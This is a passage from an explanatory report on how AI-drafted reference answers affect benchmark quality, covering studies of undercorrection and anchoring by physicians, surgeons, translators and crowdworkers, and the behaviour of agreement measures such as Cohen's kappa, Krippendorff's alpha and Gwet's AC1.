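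Working time is also an unreliable guide to quality. Participants spent about as long on wrong drafts (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), so their working times would not show where the errors were. Time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated in the raw data. After adjustment, slower participants were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong drafts, but they also rejected more right ones.

### Physicians who edit replies to patients

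The emissions task had one figure to check and one right answer. The physicians whom Biro and colleagues tested did something closer to correcting a reference answer. There were 20 of them, all in primary care, and each edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

- a misspelled drug name
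- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address the error in each of these drafts, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that only one physician fixed all four.

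For each faulty draft, seven to nine of these physicians sent it without edits, and four to eight edited the text but left the error in. A benchmark team that took edits as a sign of careful checking would have misjudged the second group.

Participants in the emissions experiment caught 82% of misspelled numbers, but at most 35% of the physicians corrected the misspelled drug name, although they knew far more about their subject. The emissions participants were asked whether one particular number was right. The physicians had to decide what to check in the reply they were editing, as annotators do with a long draft. The high catch rates for simple slips in the emissions experiment therefore probably don't carry over to long reference answers.

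Biro and colleagues suspected that the physicians' vigilance declined because most of the drafts were sound. After the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance. Beck and colleagues found no such effect when the first three drafts were all correct, but three short tables may be too few to make anyone complacent, whereas someone correcting a benchmark may read hundreds of good drafts in a row.

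This result also conflicts with a pattern in older research. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds that automation bias was weak or absent in studies where experts did a task from their real work, and stronger among crowdworkers who had no knowledge of the subject or stake in it. The physicians and the radiologists were experts doing familiar tasks, and the drafts still misled them. But the replies were simulated, and the physicians might have been more careful with real patients.

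### Why the surgeons left drafts alone

In the cataract study, the surgeons could edit 144 drafts directly and changed only 34. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that a low edit rate can mean the drafts were accurate or that nobody read them closely. Planted errors, like those in the physicians' drafts, can help a benchmark team distinguish between the two.

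The surgeons generally described the drafts as accurate in their comments, but several said they had skipped a correction because the text was "not completely wrong". One surgeon read a draft that advised patients to wait a week after surgery before washing their hair. He would have advised two weeks, but decided the difference was not worth an edit. If that draft were a reference answer, a model that recommended two weeks would lose points even though the surgeon would have given the same advice.

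The surgeons caught some plain errors. In answer to a patient's question, GPT-4o wrote that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery. One surgeon changed this to say that needles are standard for some steps, and another just had the sentence removed. Both edits removed the false statement, but only the first answered the patient's question.

Despite the skipped corrections, other surgeons in the study rated the answers based on drafts higher for accuracy, completeness and safety than the answers written from scratch. They didn't know how their colleagues had produced each answer. The answers from scratch averaged only 90 characters, against 335 for directly edited drafts, and the surgeons writing them worried about what they might be forgetting. So even an undercorrected draft can give a better reference than a busy expert would write alone.

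### Edits that don't fix the error

The two-by-two table assumes that an annotator either accepts or rejects a draft, but an annotator working on a long text can also find the faulty passage and replace it with another error. Research on machine translation has a more detailed way of counting these outcomes, since professional translators have long corrected machine drafts.

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups who corrected French machine translations of scientific abstracts. One group consisted of researchers in natural language processing, the subject of the abstracts, and the other mostly of translators, linguists and translation students. Minder and colleagues then classified each passage by what the editor had done to it:

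| What happened | Researchers | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong text, properly fixed | 255 | 194 |
| Wrong text, changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Wrong text, left alone | 68 | 131 |
| Right text, changed harmlessly | 99 | 49 |
| Right text, made wrong | 33 | 26 |

The researchers properly fixed 72% of the errors and the translators 54%. Each group edited another 8% to 9% of the errors without fixing them. The translators left 46% of the errors they faced unfixed, so counting only the 37% they didn't touch would understate their undercorrection.

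Much of the researchers' advantage probably came from knowing the subject, but Minder and colleagues had encouraged them to work on translations of their own publications, and annotators rarely know a draft's subject as well as an author knows their own paper. The translators may also have followed their profession's usual guideline to make only necessary changes.

Most edits to text that was already right did not make it wrong. The researchers made it wrong a quarter of the time, and the translators about a third of the time. These figures are hard to turn into an overcorrection rate, because a paragraph has no obvious number of right passages for an editor to leave alone. The emissions experiment did have a fixed number of right drafts.

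People can be good at correcting text when the errors stand out. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A wrongly transcribed word often makes no sense in its sentence, which gives the reader a reason to check it. Errors made by modern language models rarely stand out in this way.

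In *QE4PE* (2025), Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues tested professional translators on less conspicuous errors by planting 13 critical errors in machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. The translators could have found every error by comparing the translation with the English original beside it. Six of them, three working into Italian and three into Dutch, edited the texts without highlights and changed 44% of the errors on average. With suspicious words highlighted, other translators changed between 60% and 63%.

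All six translators dealt with a piece of added text, and five dealt with a title that the machine had translated too literally. Only three restored a missing negation, and only one noticed that two numbers had been swapped. All six missed three of the four wrong acronyms. An LLM judge is likely to check a model's answer against these details, but a reader is likely to miss them because the sentence around them reads normally.

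## Does starting from a draft change the answer people arrive at?

Even a draft with no mistakes can change a reference answer. Many questions have several defensible answers, and people who see one of them first tend to end up closer to it than they would have on their own, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, after showing that an uninformative number could sway people's estimates. Later experiments found a weaker effect in experts, as Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) recount in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*.

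Unlike undercorrection, anchoring can happen even when the draft isn't wrong. For example, an annotator could in good faith have approved either answer to the AlignBench question about clarinets and saxophones, depending on which one GPT-4 had drafted.

Some of the eye surgeons in Sharma and colleagues' study noticed that the AI drafts were influencing their answers. One said that his advice on swimming would depend on whether the patient swims in a village borewell or a city pool, whereas answers based on the drafts were much the same for everyone. Another said of the drafts, "It changes our mindset." The drafts also influenced what the answers covered. When the surgeons edited drafts directly, they made 39 deletions and 27 substitutions but only 14 additions.

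Even a moderate pull from the draft can decide which answer becomes the ground truth. Suppose that 60% of annotators working alone would give answer A, 40% would give answer B, and both are defensible. If the draft proposes B and half of those who would have chosen A accept it, 70% choose B. In a majority vote of five annotators, B would win 32% of the time without the draft and 84% of the time with it. Voting increases the draft's influence here because all five annotators saw the same draft, although it is good at removing scattered mistakes.

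### Seven thousand annotations

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, an experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. The experiment used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about vaccination and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each quote, the crowdworkers chose all the themes that applied from a list of 20 written by community workers, including "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Getting back to normal".

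Five people annotated each quote, and a theme counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested, each in a different format:

- a list under the quote, headed "Suggested tags"
- the same list, with a note that it came from AI
- the suggested themes already highlighted on the answer form

No one took part in more than one condition. Schroeder and colleagues then compared the crowd's themes with GPT-4's. The table gives the share of GPT-4's suggestions that the crowd also chose, depending on how many of the five people had to agree:

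| Agreement required | Control group | Groups that saw suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The format made some difference. All five people were most likely to agree with GPT-4 when the form already highlighted its suggestions. The note about AI can't have mattered much at the usual threshold of three, since the results for all three formats were within six points of one another. Another group saw suggestions from Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B and chose 65% of them by majority.

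Schroeder and colleagues also scored GPT-4 against the crowd's labels, as a benchmark would. They used the F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision, $P$, is the share of the model's labels that are in the reference, and recall, $R$, is the share of the reference's labels that the model also gave. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which reaches 1 only when the two sets of labels match exactly. Averaged over the 20 themes, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. GPT-4's own labels were identical in both calculations. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

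The crowdworkers did not accept everything. GPT-4's score rose from 0.13 to only 0.40 for the theme "Reflections on the conversation", and from 0.20 to 0.76 for "Health Education & Support". It stayed at 0.81 for "Discussion of post-pandemic future".

The suggestions could also have changed what a health department learned from the conversations. In the control group's labels, "Basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motive for a vaccine decision, appearing 4 times. When people labeled with GPT-4's list on the screen, it appeared 19 times and tied for second place.

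Schroeder and colleagues had no expert answer key, so it isn't clear which set of labels was better. Someone who has to consider 20 themes for every quote will overlook some, and a suggestion can remind them. GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other more (0.62) than either did with the control group. The models may have correctly labeled themes that the crowdworkers missed, or they may have shared a way of applying the themes that differed from the crowdworkers'. Either way, 0.79 is a poor estimate of how well GPT-4 agrees with people who have not seen its answers.

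### Confident but no faster

GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time, although Schroeder and colleagues had expected them to. The control group spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote, and the groups with suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds. Those groups also answered an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful, which may explain part of the difference. On average, they rated the suggestions somewhat above "somewhat helpful/accurate".

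People who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task and the community better, but their scores on simple comprehension checks did not differ significantly from the control group's. Giving benchmark annotators a draft could therefore raise their reported confidence without any evidence that their answers are better.

A repeat of the experiment on 200 quotes from conversations in Boston, with a different list of themes, gave similar results for time and confidence. But all the annotators were crowdworkers, and Schroeder and colleagues deliberately chose a subjective task on which people agreed only poorly to moderately. They suggest that specialists or members of the community in question might resist the suggestions more. Suggestions should also have less influence on questions like the AlignBench bead puzzle, where an annotator can work out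 the one right answer. However, the crowdworkers only had to pick from a list, whereas a draft reference answer also supplies the facts, their order and the wording, so it can anchor an annotator in more ways.

### Drafts before chatbots

In the early 1990s, the makers of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text with grammatical labels, compared two ways of marking each word as a noun, adjective, past participle and so on. Annotators either tagged the words by hand or corrected a program's tags. Tagging by hand took twice as long, led to twice as much disagreement among annotators and left about 50% more errors, according to the summary in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* by Fort and Sagot (2010). These results helped make correction the usual method, and projects in German, French and Arabic adopted it too.

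Fort and Sagot wanted to know how the quality of the draft mattered. Two annotators tagged 50 Penn Treebank sentences by hand and later corrected machine tags for the same sentences. For half of the sentences the tags came from a strong tagger, with an accuracy of 96.4% on a larger test set, and for the other half from a weak one, with 81.6%. Fort and Sagot used the Penn Treebank's own tags as the answer key:

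| Annotator and draft | Accuracy by hand | Accuracy with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate annotator, strong draft | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| More accurate annotator, weak draft | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Less accurate annotator, strong draft | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Less accurate annotator, weak draft | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The less accurate annotator improved with both drafts, while the more accurate one got worse with the weak draft, by about 12 words out of 523. Fort and Sagot thought the mistakes were too obvious to come from anything but a lapse in concentration, and both annotators said they had concentrated harder without a draft.

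The draft also changed the kind of mistakes the more accurate annotator made. Their errors were scattered when they worked by hand, but with the strong draft they repeatedly marked past participles as adjectives, as the tagger often did.

Two annotators and 50 sentences are weak evidence, and both had already seen the sentences when they corrected the drafts. The answer key, the Penn Treebank's tags, was also imperfect. Fort and Sagot judged the better annotator's unaided tags to be more accurate than the Treebank's, which people had made by correcting a program's output.

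In earlier work on marking the names of people and places, Fort and colleagues found that annotators also overlooked names the program had not marked. This could not happen in the tagging experiment because every word had a tag.

### Each parser wins on its own reference

Berzak and colleagues designed an experiment that could detect anchoring even without a perfect answer key. They used two parsers, Turbo and RBG, which are programs that work out the grammar of a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on and naming the relation. In "you need help", for example, "help" depends on "need" and is its object.

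Each of 360 sentences from essays by learners of English had three references. For one, a person annotated the sentence from scratch and a second person reviewed the result. For the other two, people reviewed the output of Turbo or RBG. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the annotation they were reviewing. They also had to clear a mark beside every word, so they could not approve anything by skipping it.

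Berzak and colleagues then scored both parsers on each reference. The scores are the percentage of words with the right link and the right relation:

| Reference | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated by a person, then reviewed | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output, then reviewed | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output, then reviewed | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers scored equally against the reference that a person had drafted. When a parser had drafted the reference, that parser led by 3.5 to 4.3 points. Ordinary disagreement between annotators cannot explain why the lead went to whichever parser had supplied the draft.

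Each parser also scored two to three points higher on the reference drafted by the other parser than on the human one. Parsers' outputs have some patterns in common, so a draft from one slightly raises the others' scores. If the same is true of language models, a benchmark built from GPT-4's drafts would favor GPT-4 most and slightly favor models that write like it over those that don't.

*Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026) provides some evidence of this for language models. It scores open-ended answers in Khmer against references that several models wrote. Scoring models against their own references as well raised their scores by up to 0.04 and changed eight places in a ranking of 19 models, mostly by moving the reference writers above the rest. The official ranking therefore leaves out each model's own references. AlignBench can't do the same for GPT-4 because it has only one reference per question.

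### Were the edited parses worse?

A reference corrected from a draft can be biased toward the drafter and still be as good as one written from scratch. Berzak and colleagues tested this by asking an annotator who had not worked on the sentence to choose between the references wherever they differed, without knowing where each came from.

When the references disagreed about which words to link, the judges preferred the human reference to the one based on the Turbo parser's output in 64% of cases, and to the one based on the RBG parser's output in 61%. Much of this preference came from links that only one parser had chosen. The judges preferred the human reference about 78% of the time when a reviewer had approved a link that both the other parser and the human reference contradicted, but 58% of the time when both parsers had chosen the same link.

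Berzak and colleagues therefore proposed that people review only the parts on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a related method for labelling historical documents, in which human reviewers see two conflicting model outputs instead of a single suggestion to accept or reject.

The annotators were five MIT students with two months' training and five months' work on a similar project. Berzak and colleagues think this experience made them less prone to anchoring than most annotators. The human reference may also be affected by anchoring, since the reviewer started from another person's annotation. Reviewers changed about 5% of the links and relations in the human versions, compared with 11% for Turbo and 12% for RBG.

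### A stronger parser for Czech

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*. Four annotators each worked on eight Czech texts of 1,250 words, four from scratch and the other four starting from a parser's draft. The people who wrote the annotation rules then made an answer key by settling the disagreements among the four versions of each text.

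Without any other help, annotators who started from the draft got 95.0% of links and relations right, compared with 94.5% for those who started from scratch, a difference within the margin of error. Both groups were more accurate than the parser alone. Working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long on average, but only about 1.4 times as long in total minutes. Some annotators were slower with the draft on some texts.

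One likely reason for the difference from Berzak and colleagues' results is the quality of the drafts, since a better draft has fewer errors for annotators to miss. The Czech parser had scored about 91% on similar text, although it did somewhat worse in the experiment because some of the rules had changed. The English parsers agreed with the human reference on only 82% of words, partly because the text contained learners' mistakes.

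The two results are also compatible, because a set of references can have no more errors than a handmade set and still contain errors that favor the system that drafted them. Mikulová and colleagues compared the annotations with an answer key but did not check whether the parser scored higher on references that started from its own output. They did find that annotators agreed with each other more when they shared a draft, which they attribute to the parser's influence.

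### References made from edited translations

Translation has the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers reuse post-edits, which are machine translations that translators have corrected, as references for new systems. A sentence usually has many good translations, so the choice of reference matters even when nobody has made a mistake. *REBEAL* (2026), a paper on bias in translation references, cites a 2016 study in which Fomicheva and Specia showed that the ranking of translation systems could change considerably with the reference.

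Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues at Amazon (*StalePO*, 2026) tested whether 24,220 edited English-to-Hindi translations stayed close to their original drafts. They compared each edited translation with the draft, written by an older system, and with the output of a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B, by counting the word edits needed to turn each into the edited version. The edited version was closer to the draft in 55.3% of cases and closer to the newer model's output in 23.7%. The rest were ties.

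Anchoring would produce this gap, but some of it could exist because the older system wrote more like a human translator. The comparison lacks a control, such as Hindi translations written from scratch, that would show how much of the gap this explains.

The same bias showed up when Dhaipule and colleagues used edited translations to score different versions of the newer model. They measured similarity to the reference with BLEU, a standard score based on shared sequences of words. Separately, an LLM judge checked each translation on seven aspects of quality, including accuracy, fluency and Amazon's house style, without using the reference:

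| Version of the model | BLEU | Change in share passing all seven checks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.4 | – |
| Trained to imitate edited translations | 45.8 | +1.8 points |
| Trained with the StalePO method | 36.4 | +14.9 points |

The version that did best on the quality checks scored lowest on BLEU. One reason was that the house style called for everyday loanwords, such as the English "enter" in Hindi script, but the edited references still used the formal Hindi word.

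This is a somewhat extreme case, because one version had been trained to copy edited translations and the other to avoid copying them. Professional translators who checked 2,000 passages confirmed that the StalePO version increased the share with no faults by 13.8 points, but found that accuracy had fallen by 3.5 points. Most of the improvement was in style and fluency. Still, a team that relied on BLEU would have chosen the version that imitated the old edits.

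Edited references may also favor leaving the draft unchanged. Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues (2026) collected 73,829 post-edited machine translations for *IndicQE-APE*, a benchmark that mostly covers Indian languages, and used them as references. They used four language pairs to test three systems that try to repair machine translations automatically. On three of those pairs, the unrepaired translation scored higher than all three systems.

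The systems may have made the translations worse. But each reference is an edited copy of the translation the systems were trying to repair, so a correct repair in different words would also lose points. The benchmark has no independent translations that could show which explanation is right.

People also disagree about whether a translation needs editing. For *skLEP* (2025), a Slovak benchmark, annotators reviewed 30 machine translations that a native speaker had chosen as needing an edit, and they thought 16 were fine as they were. A benchmark may therefore include translations that another reviewer would have rewritten.

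### What a good draft saves

How much time a draft saves depends on how good it is and on how much of the work remains. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) asked 30 beginners to write audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening in a video. For easy videos of about two minutes, they took these times on average:

| Starting point | Minutes |
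|---|---|
| No draft | 38 |
| Draft from a model told only to "describe the scene" | 30 |
| Draft from a model given professional guidelines and context | 14 |

Much of the beginners' work on the weaker drafts was deleting clips. They removed an average of 11.3 per session, compared with 1.1 from the better drafts. They also kept some of the drafts' wording and did not always correct subtle mistakes, so a saving of 24 minutes doesn't mean the final description was as accurate as one made from scratch.

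Fort and Sagot found that even a mediocre draft could save a lot of time when the task was simple. Their two annotators took about 7.5 and 11.5 minutes to tag ten sentences by hand, but only about 2.5 minutes each when correcting a strong draft. Some of this gain probably came from practice. Drafts from the 81.6% accurate tagger were about as quick to correct as those from the 96.4% tagger, and only the worst tagger, at 66.5%, slowed the annotators significantly. Fort and Sagot reasoned that annotators have to read every sentence anyway, so a few more corrections add little time.

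The same reasoning may explain why Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions saved no time. Their crowdworkers still had to read the quote and think about every theme, ticking a box takes hardly any time, and the suggestions added more to read.

A draft can still speed up similar work. *AnnoABSA* (2026), a tool for marking opinions about particular features of a product or service, cut the average time per example from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds in a small experiment. The paper also cites time savings of 36% for labeling X-rays and 73% for labeling propaganda in tweets. These figures don't measure whether the drafts changed the labels.

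The stronger argument for using drafts for long answers is that they make the answers more complete. The surgeons' answers were fuller and rated higher when they started from drafts. Drafts also helped the weaker of Fort and Sagot's two annotators more. If a benchmark team's annotators couldn't answer the questions themselves, as in AlignBench, they will probably produce better references from a good draft than on their own, even though the draft favors the model that wrote it.

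Annotators don't blindly accept drafts that are visibly poor. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), people given 1,832 machine labels for the situations that words describe left only 7% unchanged, revised 72% and deleted 21%. Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff found in *Pre-annotation Matters* that people annotating an Alsatian dialect adapted their effort to how good the draft seemed. This works only if annotators can see that a draft is bad, which is often difficult when a chatbot wrote it.

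## How is agreement between annotators measured, and what can it prove?

Inter-annotator agreement is how often people who judge the same items give the same judgement. Benchmark makers report it as a sign of quality, because an answer that two people reach separately probably doesn't depend on which of them the team asked. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, call this property reliability and distinguish it from validity, which means that the labels are true. If annotators disagree, some labels must be wrong or the instructions don't fit the material. But consistent labels can also be wrong, because annotators can share a prejudice and make the same mistake.

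Seeing the same draft can push annotators toward the same answers, as a shared prejudice would. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, showing annotators GPT-4's suggestions raised unanimous agreement with GPT-4's themes from 8% to as much as 38%. A benchmark team that looked only at agreement would have counted this as an improvement.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Artstein and Poesio use an example in which two people sort 100 utterances from a dialogue into statements and requests for information:

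| | A says statement | A says request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B says statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B says request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

A and B agree on 70 utterances out of 100. But they would have agreed on some of them even if both had labelled at random. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

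Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. To find $P_e$, Cohen assumed that each annotator picks labels at random but at their own usual rate. A says "statement" 30% of the time and B 40%, so both would say it by chance on $0.3 \times 0.4 = 12\%$ of utterances. Both would say "request" on $0.7 \times 0.6 = 42\%$. Then $P_e = 0.54$ and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} \approx 0.35.$$

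So A and B reached about a third of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that chance agreement comes from a model of what annotators would do if they had nothing in common, not from direct observation, and that different coefficients use different models. The coefficients can therefore give quite different values for the same labels.

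### More than two annotators

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more people. For each item, it takes the share of pairs of annotators who agree. If two of three annotators accept a draft and the third rejects it, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores 1/3. The average over all items is $P_o$. To get $P_e$, Fleiss pooled everyone's labels and added up the squared share of each label. Different people can label different items, but every item needs the same number of labels. Artstein and Poesio note that the name is misleading, because Fleiss generalized an older coefficient, Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa.

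Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between judgements of the same item and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two judgements in the whole dataset. It works with any number of annotators and allows for missing labels. The user also decides how much each disagreement counts. On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, the gap between a 4 and a 5 can count for much less than the gap between a 1 and a 5.

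Artstein and Poesio warn that when each label is a set, there are several reasonable ways to measure the distance between two sets, and each gives a different alpha. The facts in a reference answer are such a set, so an alpha for them means little unless the benchmark's makers say how they measured distance.

When two annotators assign every item to a category, alpha and Cohen's kappa can differ, because alpha pools the two annotators' labels and Cohen's kappa keeps them separate. By Artstein and Poesio's formulas, the 100 utterances give an alpha of 0.344 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.348. The difference is tiny here, but it grows when one annotator accepts far more drafts than the other. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, states that the two are mathematically equivalent in this two-annotator case, which isn't quite right.

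### When almost every draft is right

When the drafter is strong, annotators will label most drafts "right", which makes agreement hard to interpret. Artstein and Poesio give the example of a dialogue in which 95% of the utterances are statements. Two people who labelled at random at that rate would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters classified 125 cases. Both called 118 cases positive, and they disagreed about the other seven. They agreed on 94.4% of the cases, but Cohen's kappa was −0.02.

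Gwet considers such results a paradox, since the raters agreed almost all the time. But if "negative" means "this draft is wrong", one rater found two wrong drafts and the other found five, with none in common. A benchmark team would want to know that, and the near-zero kappa is a better warning of it than the 94.4% agreement.

The trouble is that kappa also falls when the annotators are perfectly good. Gwet derived a formula for raters who make their mistakes independently and are equally accurate on both kinds of item. If both have accuracy $a$ and a share $p$ of the drafts is right, it simplifies to

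$$\kappa = \frac{(2a-1)^2\,p(1-p)}{(2a-1)^2\,p(1-p) + a(1-a)}.$$

For two annotators who each judge 90% of drafts correctly, this gives:

| Share of drafts that are right | Percentage agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 82% | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 95% | 82% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.07 | 0.78 |

The annotators are equally skilled in every row. If a benchmark team replaced its drafter with a better one and kept the same annotators, kappa could fall from 0.64 to 0.25 without anyone's work getting worse.

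The last column is Gwet's own coefficient, AC1. Gwet reasoned that people agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that they probably aren't guessing much if nearly all their labels are the same. With two labels, the chance term in AC1 is

$$P_e = 2q(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the share of all labels that are positive. This is largest when the labels are evenly split and close to zero when one label dominates. In the example with 125 cases, $q$ is 0.972, so $P_e$ is only 0.054 and AC1 is 0.94.

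*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 once one outcome makes up more than 60% of the items. That threshold is cautious, since the annotators in the table would still have a kappa of 0.63 at 60%. AC1 has the opposite weakness to kappa, because it can be 0.94 even when the two raters never flagged the same case. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites Vach and Gerke, who argue that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is being estimated and doesn't repair the original estimate. Researchers often describe kappas in words, from "poor" to "almost perfect", but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that these descriptions don't apply to AC1.

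Kappa is undefined when every label is the same, because $P_e$ is then 1 and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one and on all 14 for the other. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 unless every label is the same, so the second 0.00 is therefore a value assigned by convention.

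Some medical benchmarks use macro-F1 to avoid the problem. *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses it because plain accuracy can mislead when most labels are the same. Macro-F1 treats one person's labels as the key and averages the F1 scores for the two labels. Gwet's raters would have an F1 of 0.97 for the positive label and 0 for the negative one, so their macro-F1 would be 0.49, which is less informative than the two separate scores.

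| Measure | Annotators per item | Suitable judgements | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two | Any labels | Includes agreement by chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Unordered categories | Falls when one label dominates |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Ratings on an ordered scale | Depends on the weight of each gap |
| Fleiss's kappa | Three or more, the same number for every item | Unordered categories | Falls when one label dominates |
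| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more, with gaps allowed | Categories, ratings or numbers | Depends on the measure of distance |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Unordered categories | Can hide disagreement about the rare label |

### Agreement on corrected text

These coefficients need labels, but an annotator who corrects a draft produces a text. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) had a similar problem in *Same Output, Different Gold*, where annotators marked personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service messages. The annotators could start and end each passage anywhere, so there was no fixed number of chances to agree and no way to calculate chance agreement. The researchers instead used the F1 score between the two sets of passages, which was 79.6 out of 100. Annotators who correct drafts have even more freedom because they can change any word.

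Comparing the wording of two corrected versions is a weak way to measure agreement, because both contain most of the draft. If two annotators each keep 90% of the draft's words, their versions share at least 80% of those words, even if they changed completely different passages.

The distance between a draft and its corrected version is more useful, although it measures how much people changed, not whether they agreed. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), a collection of clarified contributions to citizen consultations, reports this distance with a separate row for drafts that annotators accepted unchanged, so these aren't averaged with rewritten ones.

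To use kappa or alpha, a benchmark team has to ask its annotators a question with a fixed set of answers. One such question is whether the draft needs a correction, which each annotator judges separately. In *Edit Discovery in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a person judged this for 200 model answers, and 96.5% of the judgments matched labels derived from the benchmarks' own answers, with a kappa of 0.93. About 47% of the answers needed an edit, so neither label was common enough to distort the kappa. But the questions came from tests such as MATH-500 and GPQA, where the final answer is usually short. In a long draft, two people can agree that something needs correcting but have different sentences in mind.

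Splitting the answer into claims and having each annotator judge every claim avoids this ambiguity. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts judging whether answers stated particular claims reached an alpha of 0.53, or 0.49 when they chose among three labels. Both values were below the floors of 0.80 and 0.667 set in advance. If the list of claims comes from the draft, this method misses anything the draft left out.

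A third option is to ask a second reader whether to accept the finished reference. For *MTBBench* (2025), a benchmark on decisions in cancer care, ten experts rated 45 questions with their answers as good, in need of minor rewording or inappropriate. The choice of coefficient made a visible difference:

| Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 |
| Cohen's kappa, averaged over pairs | 0.81 |
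| Fleiss's kappa | 0.79 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.79 |

A second reader can judge the whole answer, including what it omits. But that reader, like the original annotator, sees the proposed answer first and can be anchored by it, so the two may agree only because they missed the same error.

### Two annotators and one draft

A small calculation shows how much a shared draft can distort agreement. Suppose that every question has the answer yes or no, that the two are equally common, and that two annotators working alone are each right 75% of the time, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

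$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625.$$

Chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is 0.25, which most readers would consider poor.

Now give both annotators the same draft, which is right 80% of the time. Each of them adopts it with probability 0.8, whether or not it is right, and otherwise answers alone. When the draft is right, each annotator is right with probability $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.95$. When it is wrong, they are right only if they ignore it and then answer correctly, which has a probability of $0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.15$. The accuracy of each annotator is

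$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.79,$$

and their agreement is

$$0.8\,(0.95^2 + 0.05^2) + 0.2\,(0.15^2 + 0.85^2) = 0.873.$$

Kappa has tripled to about 0.75, while accuracy has risen by only four percentage points. Each annotator accepts a wrong draft 85% of the time, so both accept it $0.85^2$ of the time, or 72%.

For comparison, suppose that two more careful annotators adopt 80% of right drafts but only 20% of wrong ones:

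| | No draft | Adopt 80% of all drafts | Adopt 80% of right drafts, 20% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each annotator | 75% | 79% | 88% |
| Percentage agreement | 62.5% | 87.3% | 82.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 10% | 17% | 4% |

The careful annotators are much more accurate, but their kappa is lower because they sometimes disagree about whether to reject a wrong draft. A team that hired the pair with the higher kappa would therefore get the less accurate pair.

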